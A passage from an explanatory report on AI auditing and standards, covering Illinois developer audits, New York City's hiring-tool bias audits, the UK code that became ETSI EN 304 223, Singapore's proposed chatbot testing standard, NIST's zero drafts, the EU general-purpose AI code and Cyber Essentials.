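The auditor must describe its methods and conflicts of interest, list any material deviations from the law's requirements, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer can remove trade secrets and sensitive security information before publication, but must describe what it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the law may not see the most important evidence unless they obtain it another way.

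The attorney general can seek a fine when a developer breaks its own framework, and a bad audit report, though not itself a violation, may help identify such breaches. This could discourage developers from making precise promises. An auditor can check whether a developer kept the promise "we will delay any model that scores above 70%", but would find it nearly impossible to fault one that wrote "we will consider appropriate delays". The fines are too small to have much effect on this in either direction, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the audit duty covers.

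The law includes some protection against vague or weak frameworks. The frameworks are public, so researchers and journalists can compare them. A developer must explain how its framework incorporates national and international standards, which will make it harder to ignore a good standard once one exists. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish its reasons within 30 days. The state could accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires independent audits at least roughly as strict. The White House accord probably wouldn't qualify, because it is voluntary.

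### What happened when New York City required audits

Legislators can also specify the test themselves. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The city's rules set out the main calculation, a disparate impact ratio that compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. Any auditor can calculate this ratio, but the rules don't set a pass mark, and a tool could have serious faults that the ratio doesn't reveal.

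New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, seems to have created little demand for audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18, or about 5%, had published one. It couldn't determine how many of the others had broken the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer could leave a manager nominally in charge, decide that the law didn't apply, and not buy an audit.

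Large AI developers will find it harder to avoid the Illinois audits in this way. Whether the law applies depends on a company's revenue and the computing power it used to train its models, which are easier to measure than how much a manager relies on a piece of software. From January 2027 large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that file. Anyone will be able to check in 2028 which companies on the list haven't published an audit.

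## How early practice turns into formal standards

Auditors in Illinois will have to rely on general auditing standards and "best practices" until a standards body agrees on a more specific standard for AI. A government can shorten that wait by giving the standards body a text to start from. The UK, Singapore and the United States have each tried this, and the British text has moved furthest through the standards process.

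### From a British code to a European standard

In November 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, published guidelines on developing AI securely. DSIT then drafted a voluntary code of practice for protecting AI systems from attack, and planned from the start to base an international standard on it.

| Date | Step | Who carried the text |
|---|---|---|
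| May to August 2024 | Consultation on a draft code with 12 principles | DSIT |
| 31 January 2025 | Final code with 13 principles | DSIT and NCSC |
| April 2025 | Technical specification, TS 104 223 | ETSI's committee on securing AI |
| September to December 2025 | Three-month vote | National standards organisations |
| December 2025 | European standard, EN 304 223 | ETSI |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline to adopt it and withdraw conflicting national standards | National standards organisations |

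The text went from draft code to European standard in about 19 months. It could have been quicker, since the government originally planned to submit the code to ETSI in September 2024, according to techUK's *Government invites views on interventions to secure Artificial Intelligence*.

The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) gives three reasons for choosing ETSI: industry has a key role there, the standards are free to read, and the process is usually fast. The consultation drew 123 responses, and of those who answered the question, 80% supported the plan and 11% opposed it. Some opponents thought no new standard was needed, while others wanted legal requirements immediately.

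DSIT made its main changes at this stage. It added a principle on disposing of data and models safely. It also replaced the term "data controllers", which already has a meaning in data protection law, with "data custodians". Only 45% of those who answered a question about the draft's level of detail thought it was detailed enough. DSIT didn't want the code to be prescriptive, so it commissioned a separate guide on how to follow the code.

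### What ETSI changed

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) contains 72 numbered provisions. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard, contains the same 72 in the same order. None of them changed from a recommendation ("should") to a requirement ("shall"), or the reverse. The differences are mostly of this kind:

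| British code | European standard |
|---|---|
| End-users include "UK consumers" | End-users include "consumers" |
| Refers readers to British data protection guidance | Explains how its roles relate to those in the EU's AI Act |
| System operators embed or deploy an AI system | System operators may also be those who maintain it |
| Cites guidance from Deloitte and Microsoft, among others | Cites neither company |

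The standard even keeps a reference to "the voluntary Code". Both texts also define "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. This presumably means those affected indirectly, but a reader could easily take it to mean those not affected at all.

ETSI may have made few changes because the consultation had already dealt with most objections. DSIT had also written the code in the language of standards, with "shall" and "should", to make the transfer easier. Alternatively, ETSI's experts may not have examined the substance very closely. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* describes the standard as "extensively reviewed", but ETSI published the first version less than three months after the British code.

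In either case, anyone who wanted to change the substance needed to respond to the British consultation in 2024. Of the responding organisations that gave a location, 54% were in the UK and only 7% were elsewhere in Europe. National standards organisations could have voted the text down in late 2025, but by then it was finished.

The standard would give a hospital some useful terms for a contract. Developers must test the security of a system before releasing it, and publish digital fingerprints so that customers can check they have received the right model. But the standard only recommends independent security testers, so a supplier can conform without hiring one. It also requires systems to "withstand" attacks without specifying a number of attacks or a pass mark. It covers only security, so a chatbot that regularly leaves out allergies could still meet it.

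A voluntary code can also become law. techUK warned of this in its response to the consultation, pointing to an earlier British code for internet-connected devices. ETSI turned that code into a standard, and Parliament later made parts of it compulsory because too few manufacturers had followed it. This precedent may make companies wary of voluntary codes, but it also gives people who want binding rules a reason to write them.

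### Singapore's proposal for testing chatbots

Singapore's proposed standard is closer to what the hospital needs. It would become Part 8 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series on AI testing. It covers systems that take in text and produce text, including those that summarise documents, and describes how to use red-teaming and benchmarks together.

The rest of the series has moved slowly. Part 2, an overview, came out in November 2025 (ISO, 2025). It appears to have begun as a project dated to January 2022 (AI Standards Hub, *ISO/IEC NP TS 12831*), which would mean it took nearly four years. Part 3, on verification and validation, reached a final draft but went back to its committee in October 2025 (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3*, 2025). A second final draft followed in February 2026.

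The vote on whether to start Part 8 closed on 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, from the German standards body DIN, gives 12 September as the start of the project. In June 2026 ISO still listed the project as newly registered, with a working group draft. If Part 8 takes as long as Part 2 seems to have taken, it will appear in mid-2029, as a technical specification rather than a full standard.

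Enterprise Singapore credits the Starter Kit and the Sandbox as foundations for the proposal. But votes on new projects usually last three months, so committee members probably received the proposal in about March 2025, before the pilot had finished and before IMDA had consulted on the Starter Kit. The proposal, reproduced in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, instead cites joint tests by government AI safety institutes in November 2024 and February 2025, Japan's guide to red-teaming, and free testing tools such as AISI's Inspect. Government testing therefore helped make the case for a standard, and lessons from the pilot can still influence the drafting.

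Some of the practical detail in Singapore's guidance won't be in the standard. The Starter Kit suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic, but the proposal rules out quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 2% of random questions, and two testers both follow the standard. The one who tries 30 questions has a 55% chance of seeing no dangerous answers and reporting a clean result, while the one who tries 300 has a 0.2% chance.

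This would disappoint the pilot participants who wanted testers to reach consistent results. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, some participants also wanted standards for individual measures, such as the accuracy of a summary. A document setting out what a good test should cover would still help the hospital reject a very poor test.

### NIST's zero drafts

NIST announced its "zero drafts" project in March 2025. A zero draft is a detailed preliminary text that NIST writes with help from anyone who wants to contribute, and then offers to a standards body as a proposal. NIST describes the process:

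1. NIST proposes topics and asks which should come first.
2. It publishes an outline for each chosen topic.
3. It writes a draft from the comments and revises it in further rounds.
4. It submits the result to a standards body, whose members can still change it.

NIST chose two of its four original topics. It published an outline on testing and evaluation in July 2025 and one on documenting models and datasets that September. In July 2026, it published a full draft on documentation for public comment, with comments due by 16 September. The testing topic still had only an outline at the end of July.

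The testing draft has also become less specific. At the launch, ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation* (2025) gave the topic as "methods and metrics" for testing. NIST now plans a general framework that won't focus on particular methods. It changed its topics partly to avoid overlap with existing standards projects, and it wants subjects mature enough to standardise. Those reasons are sensible, but a hospital that needs a way to count missing allergies will have to find one elsewhere.

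NIST's zero drafts project may not save any time overall. Eighteen months passed between its launch and the end of comments on the first draft. To save time, a zero draft that took that long would have to eliminate nearly two-thirds of the roughly 28 months that a standards body usually spends on drafting and discussion. A second round should be quicker, because in this pilot NIST had to design the process as well as write the text. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards, writes in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that his team is "excited to see whether" the process can speed up and broaden standards development.

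The case for broader participation is stronger. A patient group can email comments to NIST without joining a standards committee or paying for travel, and those comments become part of the public record. The group would have less influence once the text moved to a standards body.

### The EU's late standards and its interim code

The European Union instead wrote the law first and then asked for standards to support it. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to EPRS. The first harmonised standard took about 41 months from the request.

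The rules for most high-risk uses, such as hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time. The extra time will be worthwhile if companies have the remaining standards well before December 2027, but the two missed deadlines give reason to doubt that they will.

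By October 2026, the European Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. Developers can use a code of practice instead. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The code was due in May 2025 but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before developers' legal obligations began.

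Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the European Commission's AI code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

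Signing has a practical legal effect, though less than following a harmonised standard would:

| | Code of practice | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | No | No |
| Can a developer use it to show compliance? | Yes, for the chapters it signs | Yes, for the requirements it covers |
| Must authorities presume that the developer complies? | No | Yes |
| Who wrote or writes it? | Independent experts, with the Commission's AI Office organising the work | European standards bodies |

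The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and can expect to explain their own methods in more detail.

Under the AI Act, developers may rely on the code until a harmonised standard is published, and the standard then provides the presumption of conformity. If the Commission made its request in January 2027 and the first standard again took 41 months, it would arrive in June 2030. By then, companies would have spent nearly five years building their procedures around the code, and their experts would probably bring those procedures to the standards committee. The committee would have plenty of experience to draw on, but nearly all of it would come from companies that had followed the same code.

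### Cyber Essentials

The British government has promoted Cyber Essentials, a set of cyber security practices, for more than a decade. In 2013 it looked for a cyber security standard to recommend to ordinary businesses and decided that no existing one fully met its needs. The best known, ISO/IEC 27001, covers security management and can be demanding for a small firm. Officials worked with industry on a simpler scheme and launched it in June 2014.

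Cyber Essentials requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can access what, malware protection, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, a company answers a questionnaire and an outside body checks the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's systems.

From October 2014, the UK government required Cyber Essentials certification from suppliers bidding for certain contracts, such as those that involved handling personal information. Some private buyers copied the idea. St. James's Place, a wealth management company, required Cyber Essentials Plus certification across its network of advice firms and reported about 80% fewer security incidents afterwards.

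Researchers at Lancaster University examined 200 known vulnerabilities and found that the controls would fully or partly protect small firms' networks against almost all of them. This is good evidence about the attacks the scheme was designed to stop, which are common and use widely available tools, but not about a skilled attacker who has chosen a particular victim.

The government also reports that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. That figure probably exaggerates the effect, because careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate. If careful firms made 2 claims per 1,000 and careless firms made 20, and only the careful firms bought a certificate that did nothing, certified firms would still make 90% fewer claims.

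Take-up has been much less impressive than the results. In the government's 2024 survey of cyber security breaches, ten years after the launch, only about 12% of businesses had heard of the scheme and about 3% said they followed it. The purchasing rule applied only to companies seeking certain government contracts, and most businesses never bid for one.

The comparison with AI has limits. Security experts already agreed in 2014 that firewalls and updates were worthwhile, and a firewall is as useful to a bakery as to a law firm. Nobody has found five equally reliable controls for a medical chatbot. But buyers have found Cyber Essentials useful even though it remains a government scheme rather than an international standard, so an early practice can be worth keeping even if it never becomes a formal standard.

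### Whether early promotion brings better standards sooner

The British code is the best evidence that early work speeds up standards. It became a European standard in 19 months, less than half the time the EU needed for its first harmonised AI standard. But ETSI is usually fast, and the code consists mostly of general duties. The Commission also had to accept that the harmonised standard supported a particular law. Singapore's proposal and NIST's drafts haven't yet produced standards, so with only one finished case, we can't tell how much of the difference came from starting with a government text.

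There is even less evidence that the resulting standards are better. Nobody appears to have measured whether AI systems that meet EN 304 223 are harder to attack than those that don't. A study like Lancaster's could help by listing 200 known attacks on AI systems and checking how many the standard's 72 provisions would stop.

Some evidence supports the worry that early practice becomes entrenched. ETSI kept all 72 British provisions, and national bodies then had to withdraw any standards that conflicted with them. The American four-fifths rule also appears in AI guidance that has little to do with employment law, which shows that a familiar method can spread beyond the setting it suits.

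So far, though, these documents have mostly set general duties, such as keeping logs and managing risks, which are unlikely to become obsolete soon. ETSI sets no pass marks, Singapore's proposal has no minimum number of prompts, and NIST's testing draft won't focus on particular methods. This avoids much of the risk of entrenching a bad test, but buyers still can't compare two suppliers' results. A standard precise enough for two testers to reach the same result would also do more damage if it specified the wrong method.

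### Leaving room to change course

A government can reduce this conflict by putting the parts that change quickly in a separate document. DSIT and ETSI did this by keeping the detailed advice in a guide, which is easier to revise than the standard. A health authority could likewise require every supplier to test for missing allergies, and publish the number of test cases and the pass mark in an annex that it updates each year.

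Contracts and laws also need to specify which version applies. If the hospital's contract cites EN 304 223 V2.1.1, the supplier has to meet the December 2025 text, however old it becomes. If the contract omits the version number, then under ETSI's usual rule for references, the latest version applies, even if neither side has read the changes. A reasonable compromise is to name a version and require both sides to adopt its replacement within, say, 12 months unless one of them objects in writing.

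Expiry dates make revisions take effect. A Cyber Essentials certificate lasts a year, so when the scheme's owners extended the requirements for cloud services in 2022, certified companies had to meet the new rules at their next renewal. Purchasing rules could also expire. If a rule requiring a particular chatbot test ended after three years, officials would have to show that the test still worked before renewing the rule. Without an expiry date, critics would have to persuade officials to reopen a rule that firms had already paid to follow.

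Those decisions depend on data about failures, which testers rarely publish. Suppose an organiser plants 20 faults in a chatbot, and the approved test finds 14 of them while a new test finds 18. Suppliers have no reason to switch if the rule names the approved test, but if it accepts any test that finds at least 14, firms can compete to find more and officials can raise the minimum as methods improve. The organiser would also have to publish which kinds of fault each test missed, since the new test would be a poor choice for the hospital if it missed every fault involving allergies.

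Wide participation can reveal problems before a text becomes hard to change, but only if it begins early. The European Ombudsman called for openness in European AI standards more than three years after the Commission first requested them. Small organisations also need time and money to take part. A government that wants nurses and patients to comment on a testing standard could pay for their time during the first draft and publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting their proposals.
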